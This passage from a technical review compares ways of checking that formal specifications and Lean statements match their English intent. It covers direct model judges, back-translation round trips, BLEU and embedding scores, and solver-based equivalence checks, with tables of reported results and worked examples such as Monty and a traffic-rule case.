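The round trip lost because it rejected half of the good statements, but it accepted only about a tenth as many bad ones as the direct comparison did. Unlike F1, macro recall counts correct rejections of defective statements. If the test contained 50 defective statements for every 100 faithful ones, the round trip would win on macro recall, by 71 to 63. With equal numbers it would lose, by 73 to 82. Yu and colleagues do not report the proportion, so the round trip might have won their experiment under macro recall, the measure that Amster and colleagues used.

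It is unclear how to read the table. Yu and colleagues write that the round trip's low recall meant it missed many inconsistencies, which would make recall the share of defects found. Elsewhere they treat a wrongly accepted statement as a false positive, which fits the definitions above. If recall is instead the share of defects found, the round trip raised few false alarms but missed half of the defects, an extreme version of claimcheck's result on Lean.

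On the more likely reading, the two papers disagree about false alarms, possibly because they used different models. The sweep above suggests that an old judge like DeepSeek-V3 should have made the round trip look *better*. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the back-translations, and a garbled description of a faithful statement leads to a rejection. Amster and colleagues always used Haiku or Gemini as the back-translator in the sweep, so they did not test a weak one.

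The prompts also differed. Yu and colleagues asked their direct judge to break the problem into components, match them one by one and explain its reasoning, whereas Amster and colleagues allowed theirs to answer only yes or no. The round trip in *Mathesis* followed an older method from a project called Lean Workbook. Yu and colleagues do not print its prompt, which may have lacked a list of harmless differences like claimcheck's.

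LeanScorer's result suggests that a direct judge can improve without any back-translation. One model call lists the conditions and conclusions of the problem, and another compares each of them with the Lean statement. The method rejects any statement with a major inconsistency and tolerates a few minor ones. Amster and colleagues did not include a direct judge of this kind, so some of claimcheck's lead may come from splitting the work into two steps rather than from translating the formula into English. (LeanScorer's inventors ran the comparison, and they chose its acceptance threshold.)

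In another unfavourable result, reported in *SemantEq* (2026), Yousefzadeh and Cao found in 2025 that a back-translation judge disagreed widely with human reviewers on miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems.

### Errors that models make themselves

The defects in *Mathesis* were also natural, so each was a plausible mistake for a model to make. Yu and colleagues give two examples from a problem that asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic. In one, the Lean version assumes that the sequence is arithmetic. A blind back-translation should expose this, since it would read "assume the sequence is arithmetic, and prove that it is arithmetic."

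The other version gets the sum of the first *n* terms wrong. It sums *a*₀ through *a*ₙ₋₁, but the sequence in the problem starts at *a*₁, so for *n* = 1 it gives *a*₀ instead of *a*₁. A back-translator could easily hide the mistake by writing "the sum of the first *n* terms", whereas a direct judge is at least given the formula with its indices.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well a direct judge detects natural errors in program specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 Verus specifications that it had written, using the problem statement and a few test cases. It accepted 49 (25.7%) of the 191 specifications that failed the benchmark's tests and disputed 26 (7.7%) of the 336 that passed. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was faulty, and possibly more, because passing the tests does not prove a specification faithful.

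This amounts to a macro recall of 83.3, about the same as Sonnet's as a plain direct judge. But Codex's main error was accepting defective specifications, as the argument about expectations predicts, whereas Sonnet's on Lean was disputing faithful statements. The direct judge in *Mathesis* was also too lenient, on the likelier reading of the table. Another possible cause of Codex's leniency is that it was judging its own work and could repeat the misreading that caused the error.

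One of Codex's faulty specifications was for a problem that asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. The specification requires only that the numbers in a pair are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Because this condition is necessary, it looks right to someone who already has common divisors in mind. A blind back-translator would presumably write "no pair consists of two even numbers", which is plainly a different requirement. Agarwal and colleagues did not try back-translation, and nobody has yet compared it with a direct judge on a large set of natural errors in program specifications.

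Comparing the two methods requires trustworthy labels. Agarwal and colleagues get theirs from tests. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gets its labels from blinded human reviewers, who examine both Lean statements that the model judge accepted and ones it rejected. This reveals missed defects as well as false alarms.

An audit can also use both methods. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audits Lean theorems from a textbook with a direct judge and with a blind back-translation. Both methods use the same rubric, which is whether the formal statement and the textbook's each imply the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes the back-translations, and gpt-oss-120b, a model from a different family, compares them with the textbook, to reduce the chance that both models miss the same errors. If a person reviews every statement that either method disputes, the audit misses only the defects that both methods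 miss, but the person also has to check the false alarms from both.

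## Do scores comparing two prose texts track intent?

Many systems compare the original English with the blind back-translation by computing a score, which they use to rank candidate specifications or reject those below a cut-off. The score is useful only if faithful specifications tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. Measuring how similar two sentences are is a different task, because a small change in wording can change which program is required, and the same requirement can be worded in very different ways.

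### Five scores and two back-translations

Suppose a requirement contains the condition "the index is at most the size of the list", and two candidate specifications back-translate like this:

- "the index is less than the size of the list", which is unfaithful, because for a list of three items it excludes index 3
- "the index does not exceed the length of the list", which is faithful

The oldest kind of score counts shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares a text with a reference. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) gives the formula as

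BLEU = BP × exp(*w*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

where *p*ₖ is the share of the text's *k*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and each weight *w*ₖ is usually 1/*n*. BP penalizes texts shorter than the reference. All three sentences here have ten words, so BP is 1. With sequences of up to four words, the unfaithful sentence scores

(8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The faithful sentence shares 6 of 10 single words, 3 of 9 pairs, 1 of 8 triples and none of the 7 four-word sequences, so it scores 0. A common adjustment for short texts replaces a count of zero with 0.1, which raises the score to about 0.14.

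Cosine similarity compares sentences through their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, after training that gives related sentences similar numbers. If E(*r*) and E(*c*) are the embeddings of the requirement and the back-translation, the score is

cos(*r*, *c*) = E(*r*) · E(*c*) / (‖E(*r*)‖ ‖E(*c*)‖)

The cosine similarity of two sentences' embedding vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Swapping the sentences doesn't change the score, so it cannot show which sentence is stricter.

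Natural language inference does have a direction, since a model decides whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Requiring entailment in both directions tests whether the texts are equivalent. Researchers have also applied this method to statutes. The last two scores come from a language-model judge, which either gives a single yes or no, as in Clover, or matches the two texts clause by clause.

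| Score | "less than the size" (unfaithful) | "does not exceed the length" (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.53 | 0, or 0.14 with the adjustment |
| Cosine similarity | probably high, since the topic and most words are the same | probably high |
| Two-way inference | fails, because "at most" does not entail "less than" | passes |
| Yes-or-no judge | fails if the model considers the endpoint | passes unless the wording misleads the model |
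| Clause coverage | loses points if the model compares the endpoints | full marks |

BLEU ranks the texts in the wrong order. Two-way inference, which checks whether each text entails the other, tests the right relation, but its results are only as reliable as the model's inferences. The direction of entailment also depends on where a condition appears. "The index is less than the size" entails "the index is at most the size", but the entailment reverses when these conditions are the "if" part of a guarantee, because a guarantee for every index up to and including the size also covers the smaller indexes.

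### The dispute in machine translation

Translators of ordinary languages have argued about such scores for decades. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online translation systems and back. The BLEU scores of the round trips and the forward translations were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), so a good round trip did not indicate a good forward translation. A second measure, based on matching words, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful. Round trips also failed to distinguish easy texts, such as *Goldilocks*, from hard ones.

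One cause was that a bad translation can be easy to reverse. A system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then back into perfect English. Conversely, a sentence about a home page had an acceptable Italian translation but came back garbled. Somers also had doubts about the result, because both measures reward matching words even when the text makes no sense.

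Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced much of the problem to copying. Older statistical systems left unknown words untranslated, which lowered the forward score but guaranteed that those words came back unchanged. Across six language pairs, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when the systems dropped them. The rank correlations were much less extreme, at −0.40 to 0.20 with copying and 0.20 to 1.00 without, so the change in sign is better supported than the nearly perfect correlations.

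Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced BLEU with scores based on embeddings and compared the results with human ratings. For ranking whole systems that translate out of English, the average correlation across eight languages rose from 0.22 with BLEU to 0.65 with BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings. For individual sentences, the rank correlation with human ratings averaged only 0.27 out of English and 0.12 into English.

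The two kinds of result can both be true because errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences. A specification check, however, uses only one text, and Allamanis and colleagues' round-trip score for code has the same limitation.

Moon and colleagues also tested the scores on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. In one pair, the first sentence says that a new tower called Southport Tower stands at the end of Macleod Trail, and the second swaps the two names. The sentences contradict each other, but the cosine score ranked them the 4,374th most similar of 8,000 pairs. BERTScore did better and ranked them 7,505th. Both kinds of embedding score beat word overlap at this task overall, which probably explains much of their advantage on round trips.

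Newer results are more favourable, but again only for ranking. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and users' ratings, based on six versions of three models. They also found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduce awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, a back-translator could apparently turn "Kim" back into the original's "Kim Jong Un", hiding the fact that the first translation had dropped part of the name. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, describes round trips as only partially rehabilitated.

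A back-translator can copy a predicate's name, such as `sorted`, from the specification into its prose. The prose then matches the requirement's wording even if the predicate is defined wrongly.

### Monty

In July 2026, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali introduced Monty, the system with clause-by-clause coverage, in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. Monty turns English statements about Java methods into assertions a program can check. Their main example is `ArrayList.add(index, element)`, which inserts an element into a list and shifts the later ones along. If the index is valid, the list must hold the new element at that index afterwards. A list of three items has four valid indexes, 0 to 3, because an element can go at the end.

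Monty has a language model write five candidate assertions and tests each for *validity*, checking that it compiles, that evaluating it causes no runtime error, and that the method satisfies it on automatically generated inputs. Separately, a model translates the assertion back into English, and a judge compares the translation's clauses with the requirement's, giving a score from −1 (complete contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). Monty averages eight such scores and discards candidates whose average is below 0.6.

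| Candidate | Compiles | Evaluates safely | Holds in tests | Clause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, correct | yes | yes | yes | 1.000 |
| 1, fails if the element is null | yes | no | not run | 1.000 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.875 |
| 3, "less than" the size | yes | yes | no | 0.525 |
| 4, extra parenthesis | no | not run | not run | 1.000 |

In candidate 1's back-translation, the index is correctly "at most" the size of the list, but in candidate 3's it is "less than" the size, which the judge noticed leaves out an edge case. Testing alone could not have revealed this error, because the assertion only covers fewer insertions, and a correct method still satisfies it. Candidate 3 did fail the tests, so it presumably contains another fault. An assertion that is too weak can therefore pass every test, and only the clause score can count against it.

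The margin here was small, and the judge's prompt gives conflicting instructions. It lists the inclusion or exclusion of endpoints among the things to compare, but it also tells the model to ignore fine-grained details and tolerate small additions such as edge-case handling.

Monty then keeps the highest-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the highest-scoring one that failed, dropping either if it scored below 0.6. It keeps a failing assertion because the programmer may be looking for a bug, in which case the assertion should fail. If both remain, Monty finds an input on which they differ and prompts the programmer for what should happen. For candidates 0 and 1, that input is a null element. In the experiments, a program with access to the correct assertion answered these questions. The answers rarely mattered, because on the main dataset of 416 tasks, each model had only nine cases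 in which Monty had to choose between two candidates and at least one was correct.

### Higher precision, mostly from silence

Liu and colleagues compared Monty with simply taking the model's first answer. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small open model, precision (here the share of returned assertions that are correct) rose from 75% to 91.6% on the main dataset. In numbers of tasks:

| | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
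|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 416 | 312 | 104 | 0 |
| Monty | 344 | 315 | 29 | 72 |

Monty produced only three more correct answers, so nearly all the improvement comes from withholding wrong ones. That still helps someone who intends to rely on the answers it gives. On 39 requirements that one of the researchers wrote by hand, precision rose from 64.1% to 85.2%, while correct answers fell from 25 to 23.

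Monty has less room to improve the results of better models. On a subset of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's first answer was correct 90.6% of the time, and Monty raised precision to 92.6%.

The main dataset is also a favourable test, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its requirements by describing the correct assertions, so each requirement is a back-translation of the right answer. An assertion counts as correct if a search with generated inputs found no difference from the reference assertion, which is weaker than a proof.

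### How a weak score can help

To compare scores without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful specification scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Liu and colleagues report these values for candidates written by GPT-oss, a larger open model:

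| Method | Main subset | Buggy code | Wrong assertions | Hand-written | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.690 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Simple comparison with the back-translation | 0.565 | 0.464 | 0.682 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| Two-way inference | 0.554 | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.737 | 0.608 |
| Clause coverage, without code context | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| Clause coverage, with code context | 0.611 | 0.510 | 0.744 | 0.664 | 0.659 |

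Even the best method ranks a faithful candidate above an unfaithful one only about two times in three. It is close to guessing on buggy code, and two-way inference does better than it on the hand-written requirements. Monty originally used inference, but Liu and colleagues found the models too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

The table gives little support for back-translation itself. Clause coverage scores higher than the direct judge only when it includes the surrounding code, which the direct judge also has.

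A score this weak can still sit inside a useful system if most candidates are right to begin with. Let *π* be the share of candidates that are faithful, *r* the share of those that the filter accepts (its recall), and *f* the share of unfaithful candidates that it lets through. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For Qwen's candidates on the main dataset, the 0.6 cut-off alone gives 79.9% precision and 91.8% recall. If about 75% of all candidates are correct, as among the first answers, *f* is about 0.69. The filter then accepts more than two thirds of the wrong candidates, which would make it a poor reward for training a model, and raises precision by only about five points. The rest of the rise to 91.6% presumably comes from the validity tests and from choosing the best of five candidates, though Liu and colleagues do not separate these effects.

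If only one candidate in six were right, the same *r* and *f* would give a precision of about 21%. Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they used descriptions of deliberately wrong assertions. Qwen's first answer matched the description in 11 of 66 cases, and the cut-off alone gave a precision of 18.6%. Monty as a whole returned 22 answers, of which five were correct. The models tended to write assertions that were true of the code instead of the false ones described, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants assertions to expose bugs.

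### Comparisons with expert judgments

In studies of formalized mathematics, BLEU scores comparing Lean code with a reference version match experts' labels poorly. *SemantEq* cites a 2023 finding by Azerbayev and colleagues that BLEU did not track expert judgments of accuracy. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) set each method's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 3% of faithful Lean statements. At those cut-offs, BLEU caught 30.1% of the unfaithful statements, comparison with a back-translation caught 58.9%, and a direct judge caught 63.3%.

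The direct judge caught more errors than back-translation in all four categories tested, where the errors were generated by fixed rules. It caught 74% of errors in the order of quantifiers, against 66% for back-translation. Both did worst on errors about mathematical types, catching 42% and 40% respectively. These differences deserve some caution because the paper's counts of examples add up to 2,132 instead of the stated 2,183. On 384 statements written by a model, the direct judge's agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.58, compared with 0.81 between the experts.

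Another approach is to train the scorer. *FormalAlign* (2024) trains a language model on pairs of informal and formal statements. A cross-entropy loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the right formal text, and a contrastive loss pushes its internal representations of informal and formal statements together when they match and apart when they don't. The trained model scores a formal statement against the original prose without a back-translation. Its training objective is closer to the real goal than general similarity is, but it can hardly learn to separate "at most" from "less than" unless its mismatched pairs include differences that small. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of score does not check implication, so it can err in both directions.

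Han and colleagues also show that the rate of agreement with experts can be misleading. They collected Lean versions of postgraduate and research-level theorems, and only 17.8% of the versions that compiled were faithful. A panel of three frontier models judged these directly, with three votes each, and the majority verdict agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time. Rejecting every statement would have agreed 82.2% of the time, and the panel accepted only 9.3% of the faithful statements. On an easier set, where 80% of the statements were faithful, the panel agreed with the experts 80% of the time, the same rate as accepting every statement.

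In *Beyond Compilation*, an output counts as faithful if it compiles and two direct judges both grade it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs from one system, but the published counts imply that accepting everything that compiled would have agreed on 53. LeanScorer, which combines scores for the separate parts of a statement, agreed on 45, though it ran on an older model. Reviewers also confirmed 54 of the two judges' 67 rejections of another system's output, which is a better sign for the judges.

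That share falls as the formalizers improve. One of the two judges, GPT-5.2, also graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. A review by two other model setups found real translation errors in only four of them. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, so its grades for the newer models mostly reflect the judge's accuracy rather than theirs.

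## How can a solver test whether meaning survived a round trip?

A solver can often prove that two formulas are equivalent, but no program can prove that two English sentences mean the same thing. Some round trips therefore re-formalize the back-translation and have a solver compare the new formula with the original.

Suppose a traffic rule reads "yield unless the light is green". A model formalizes it as "if the light is not green, yield". Later in the round trip, the model writes "yield exactly when the light is not green". With one light and one driver, there are only four situations:

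| Light | Driver | If not green, yield | Yield exactly when not green |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | yields | allowed | forbidden |
| green | does not yield | allowed | allowed |
| not green | yields | allowed | allowed |
| not green | does not yield | forbidden | forbidden |

The formulas disagree only about a driver who yields at a green light.

A solver finds this difference by searching for values of the variables that make one formula true and the other false. In SMT-LIB, the usual input language for SMT solvers, the search looks like this:

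```
(declare-const green Bool)
(declare-const yield Bool)
(assert (not (= (=> (not green) yield)
                (= yield (not green)))))
(check-sat)
```

Here `=>` means "if … then", and `=` means that two yes-or-no values match. The solver returns `sat`, for "satisfiable", and can supply the values green = true and yield = true. If the later formula had been "if the driver does not yield, the light is green", the solver would have returned `unsat`, because that sentence is true in exactly the same situations as "if the light is not green, yield", even though it looks quite different.

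The counterexample does not settle which formula is right. People use "unless" in both ways, and a traffic authority might well want to prohibit drivers from holding up traffic at a green light.

### What the comparison needs

Both formulas have to use the same vocabulary. If one contains `yield` and the other `give_way`, the solver treats the two names as unrelated and reports a difference. Amrollahi and colleagues include a fixed list of declarations in every prompt to prevent this. In their list for traffic law, `speed` is a number that depends on a vehicle and a time. They sketched each list by hand, had a language model extend it, and edited the result. A list for one area of law can contain nearly 200 predicates.

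Clark and Katz match the names afterwards instead. Their program pairs predicates that take the same number of arguments and have names that differ only in capitalization, underscores or inflection. It can match `Saw` with `see`, but it does not pair synonyms.

The solver also needs facts that people take for granted. "Yield if the light is red or amber" is equivalent to "yield if the light is not green" only if the light always shows exactly one of the three colours. If `red`, `amber` and `green` are separate yes-or-no variables, the solver will report a light that shows nothing at all as a counterexample. Declaring the colour as one variable with three possible values prevents this. (It also leaves broken traffic lights out of the specification, which may or may not be acceptable.)

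How hard it is to check equivalence depends on the logic. In propositional logic, which combines yes-or-no statements, a solver could in principle try every case. For regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters, a program can convert each pattern into the smallest automaton that recognizes the same strings and check whether the two automata have the same structure. First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and no program can decide equivalence for every pair of its formulas, while theorem statements in Lean are even harder to compare.

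Solver timeouts may matter less than they seem to. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) report in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* that only 0.66% of their results involved a timeout. The test must still specify how to treat them. Amrollahi and colleagues counted seven rules as failures because the final check returned "unknown" or an error. Clark and Katz's program gives the solver three seconds per comparison and abstains if an unfinished comparison could have changed the verdict. Counting a timeout as a failure may wrongly flag a faithful formula, while abstaining leaves the formula for a person to check.

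### Starting from a formula

Karia and colleagues use the equivalence check to measure how well language models translate. Their benchmark, AutoEval, generates random formulas from a grammar. In the grammar for propositional logic, a formula is a statement, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "or". Applying these rules repeatedly produces formulas of any size that a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

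The model describes the formula in English. The same model then turns the English back into a formula in a fresh session, with only the description and the vocabulary. An automatic prover tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Scripts check that the description doesn't copy parts of the formula, which would make the return trip trivial.

In one example, *p*₁ stands for "it is raining today" and *p*₂ for "it was sunny yesterday". The starting formula is *p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ∧ *p*₁, where ∧ means "and". A model might describe this as sunny weather yesterday and rain today, then translate that description back as *p*₁ ∧ *p*₂. The new formula omits the repeated *p*₁, but the prover correctly accepts the two formulas as equivalent.

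The benchmark has about 85,000 formulas in five sets. One uses propositional logic, with each formula containing up to 40 operators such as "and" and "not". Two use first-order logic, one with made-up names and one with English verbs and people's names. One consists of regular expressions. The last uses 3-CNF, a restricted form of propositional logic in which a formula is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives.

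Karia and colleagues tested 17 models. Short formulas usually kept their meaning, but no model reached 50% on logic formulas with more than 20 operators, except on 3-CNF, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect even on the longest formulas, which have 59 operators. Karia and colleagues had tuned their prompts on the 3-CNF set, so these scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. Even so, length alone cannot explain the failures. A 3-CNF formula reads naturally as a list, whereas the other formulas nest brackets inside brackets, which ordinary English has no good way of expressing. Many failures came from misplaced parentheses or misreading which operator applies first.

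Some failures occurred on very small formulas. In this table, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

| Original | Description, in short | Re-formalization | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*p*₁₁ ∧ ¬*p*₈ | *p*₁₁ and *p*₈ are not both true | ¬(*p*₁₁ ∧ *p*₈) | the description turned "neither" into "not both" |
| ¬*p*₃ ∧ ¬*p*₇ | *p*₃ is not true and *p*₇ is also not true | ¬*p*₃ ∨ ¬*p*₇ | the re-formalization turned "and" into "or" |
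| ¬*p*₂ ∧ *p*₅ ∧ ¬*p*₆ | the first is false, the second true, the third false | ¬*p* ∧ *q* ∧ ¬*r* | the description left out the names |

The prover reports all of these simply as failures, so someone has to read the English to find out that the description of *p*₃ and *p*₇ was good.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not do much better at first. Karia and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 on about 400 formulas. In workshop slides with the same title, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2025) report that reasoning models were at most 50% accurate on logic formulas with 25 or more operators. They report that GPT-5 does better but still leaves "significant room for improvement". Models have advanced a good deal since then, so the 50% figure is probably out of date.

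How much random formulas reveal about real specifications is also debatable. Karia and colleagues point out that formal specifications often have hundreds of operators, but people usually divide these into separate clauses and named definitions, which are easier to describe than one formula with 20 randomly nested operators.

The experiment gives good evidence for using a solver. Karia and colleagues also asked language models to judge whether two formulas were equivalent and told them to reason step by step. The models' accuracy fell sharply once the formulas were more than toy examples.

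### Can this loop judge a formalization?

AutoEval needs no original request because it measures the translation against the generated formula. Clark and Katz instead tried the same loop as a way to judge whether a formula matches an English sentence. They started with correct formulas and made one deliberate change to each, such as reversing an "if … then" or removing a "not". Three small language models then translated each formula into English and back. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA consist of short, regular sentences, while LongFaithCheck's sentences were built to contain seven to ten predicates.

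| Sentences | Correct formulas accepted | Altered formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 79–90% | 22–47% |
| PrOntoQA | 86–94% | 16–25% |
| LongFaithCheck | 0.2–5% | 96–99.9% |

The ranges cover the individual models and their majority vote. Macro recall was between 50 and 63, and accepting everything would score 50.

On the short sentences, the check accepted most of the errors because this loop never uses the original English sentence. With a perfect translator, the check would accept every altered formula, so the rejections came from mistranslations. These were more common for altered formulas than for correct ones (22% against 10% for one model on ProofWriter), perhaps because the models changed the altered formulas back towards more natural statements.

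Hardly any formulas for the long sentences, correct or incorrect, survived the round trip. The prompts for these sentences contained no naming conventions, so mismatched names may have caused some of the failures.

The round trip seemed to do better on formulas that the models had written themselves, with a macro recall of up to 86.0. But many of the wrong formulas were malformed, and any program that reads formulas will reject those. Accepting every well-formed formula scored higher than the best round trip on three of the four sets Clark and Katz used (89.2 against 86.0 on ProofWriter, for example). The round trip scored higher only on PrOntoQA, with 72.2 against 58.0.

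### Starting from a rule

Amrollahi and colleagues start from prose, using 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 wildlife rules from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. In separate calls, one model formalizes each rule, translates the formula back into prose, and formalizes that prose again. The Z3 solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6, they were equivalent for 44.7% of the traffic rules and 62.3% of the wildlife rules. With GPT-5.2, the figures were 61.3% and 67.1%.

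When the formulas differ, a model looks for the faulty step using the rule, both formulas and the back-translation. It first compares the rule with the original formula. If they match, it compares that formula with the back-translation. If those also match, it attributes the failure to the re-formalization. Its explanation may refer only to the two texts on either side of the faulty step. Another model call uses the explanation to repair that step, and the system then repeats any later steps. This can happen up to three times.

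In the traffic-light example, suppose the rule was formalized as "if the light is not green, yield" and back-translated as "drivers yield when the light is not green, and only then". The words "and only then" made the re-formalization forbid yielding at a green light. The diagnostician should accept the original formula and attribute the failure to the back-translation. Once the repair removes those three words, the re-formalization should match the original formula.

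In this example, the repair corrected the English and left the formalization of the rule unchanged, so it turned a false alarm into a pass. Much of the improvement that Amrollahi and colleagues report could be of this kind. In Claude's repairs of the traffic rules, the diagnostician attributed 25% of the failures to the original formalization, 21% to the back-translation and 55% to the re-formalization, so about three quarters of the repair rounds left the original formula unchanged. A higher pass rate is useful because people have fewer failures to investigate, but it does not measure improvement in the formalizations.

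### Who should diagnose the fault?

To find out whether diagnosis helps, Amrollahi and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods, repairing a randomly chosen step and starting the whole round trip again. Each method had up to three attempts. The table shows the share of rules with equivalent formulas:

| Rules and translator | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosis by the same model | Diagnosis by Claude |
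|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Even repairs without a diagnosis added 10 to 23 percentage points. For Claude, diagnosis gave the best results, although its lead on the wildlife rules disappeared when Amrollahi and colleagues averaged two further runs. For GPT, starting again worked better than using its own diagnosis.

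GPT attributed 83% of the traffic failures and 97% of the wildlife failures to the original formalization. Repairing that step means repeating the other two steps, so GPT's repairs amounted to starting again with an extra call for the diagnosis. On the wildlife rules, these repairs took 26 model calls per repaired rule, compared with 12 for starting again.

Much of this was caused by the instructions, which told the diagnostician to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and repeated GPT's first diagnoses, the share attributed to the original formalization fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. The choice of model also mattered. Given the original instructions and GPT's translations, Claude chose the original formalization in 48% of traffic cases and 45% of wildlife cases. With Claude diagnosing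 and GPT still doing all the translations and repairs, the pass rates rose to the 90.7% and 94.7% in the last column, and the number of calls per repair on the wildlife rules fell to six.

A model with a different distribution of diagnoses is not necessarily more accurate. The only direct test of accuracy used 11 of Claude's failures. An annotator who did not know the system's diagnoses marked the step where meaning was first lost, and agreed with the system in seven cases.

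The diagnostician is also the only part of the system that judges a formula directly against the original rule, but it receives only rules that have failed the equivalence check. If both formulas contain the same mistake, the rule passes and the diagnostician never checks it.

### Does passing mean that the formula is faithful?

Amrollahi and colleagues tested this with two-way inference, using a small model called BART to compare each rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having *drifted* if BART found the texts contradictory or unrelated. They left out cases where BART considered the back-translation merely stricter than the rule, because wordy but accurate back-translations often got that label. These are the results after repair, with each model diagnosing its own failures:

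| Rules and model | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 1.88 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1.88 |

Failing rules drifted more often in all four cases. Some of the counts are tiny, and one fewer drifting rule among Claude's traffic failures would bring the ratio there below 1. But the pattern also appears before any repair, when 15.1% of passing rules and 24.1% of failing rules had drifted. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of passing rules drifted. When Claude diagnosed GPT's failures, the drift rate among passing rules stayed within about a percentage point of what it had been.

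The weakness of this test is that both measures depend on the back-translation. BART compares it with the original rule and is not given a formula, while the solver checks a round trip that includes it. If a model formalizes a rule correctly but mistranslates the formula into English, BART will probably still find drift and the solver will probably still find a difference. Some of the association between the two measures must therefore come from bad back-translations.

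A small human study avoids this problem. One of the paper's authors, who has training in formal methods, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the rules themselves, without knowing the solver's verdicts.

| Solver's verdict | Fully faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The failing formulas were wrong more often (27% versus 7%), but a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in five. "One detail wrong" can mean a wrong bound or a missing qualifier, and either can matter a great deal in a specification.

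Of the 11 formulas that failed, 8 were faithful, so a failure usually did not mean the formalization was wrong. This fits the large share of failures that Claude attributed to the later steps.

Many faulty formulas may pass the test, because so many formulas pass overall. After repair, 194 of Claude's 227 rules passed. If the error rates in the human study applied to all of them, about 14 passing formulas and 9 failing ones would have a detail wrong, and a reviewer who read only the failures would miss more than half of the faulty formulas. That estimate depends on a single faulty formula among the 14 that passed in that study, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

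### Rules that resisted repair

For at least one of the two models, 26 rules still failed after every method of repair. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring patterns among them, given here with invented examples:

- *Missing vocabulary.* The list of declarations has no predicate for something in the rule, so the two formalizations use different substitutes. If there is no term for hazard lights, one formula might mention turn signals and the other headlights.
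- *Compound conditions.* The two formulas group "and" and "or" differently. "Hunters need a licence and a stamp or a permit" could require a licence and one of the other two, or it could let a permit replace both. A hunter with only a permit separates the readings.
- *Exceptions.* A rule lifts a duty, and the back-translation turns this into a positive statement. "Drivers need not yield when an officer waves them on" becomes "drivers proceed without yielding when an officer waves them on", and the re-formalization then forbids yielding.
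- *Conditional thresholds.* A number depends on something else, and the dependence disappears. A limit of 70 by day and 65 at night becomes a limit of 70.

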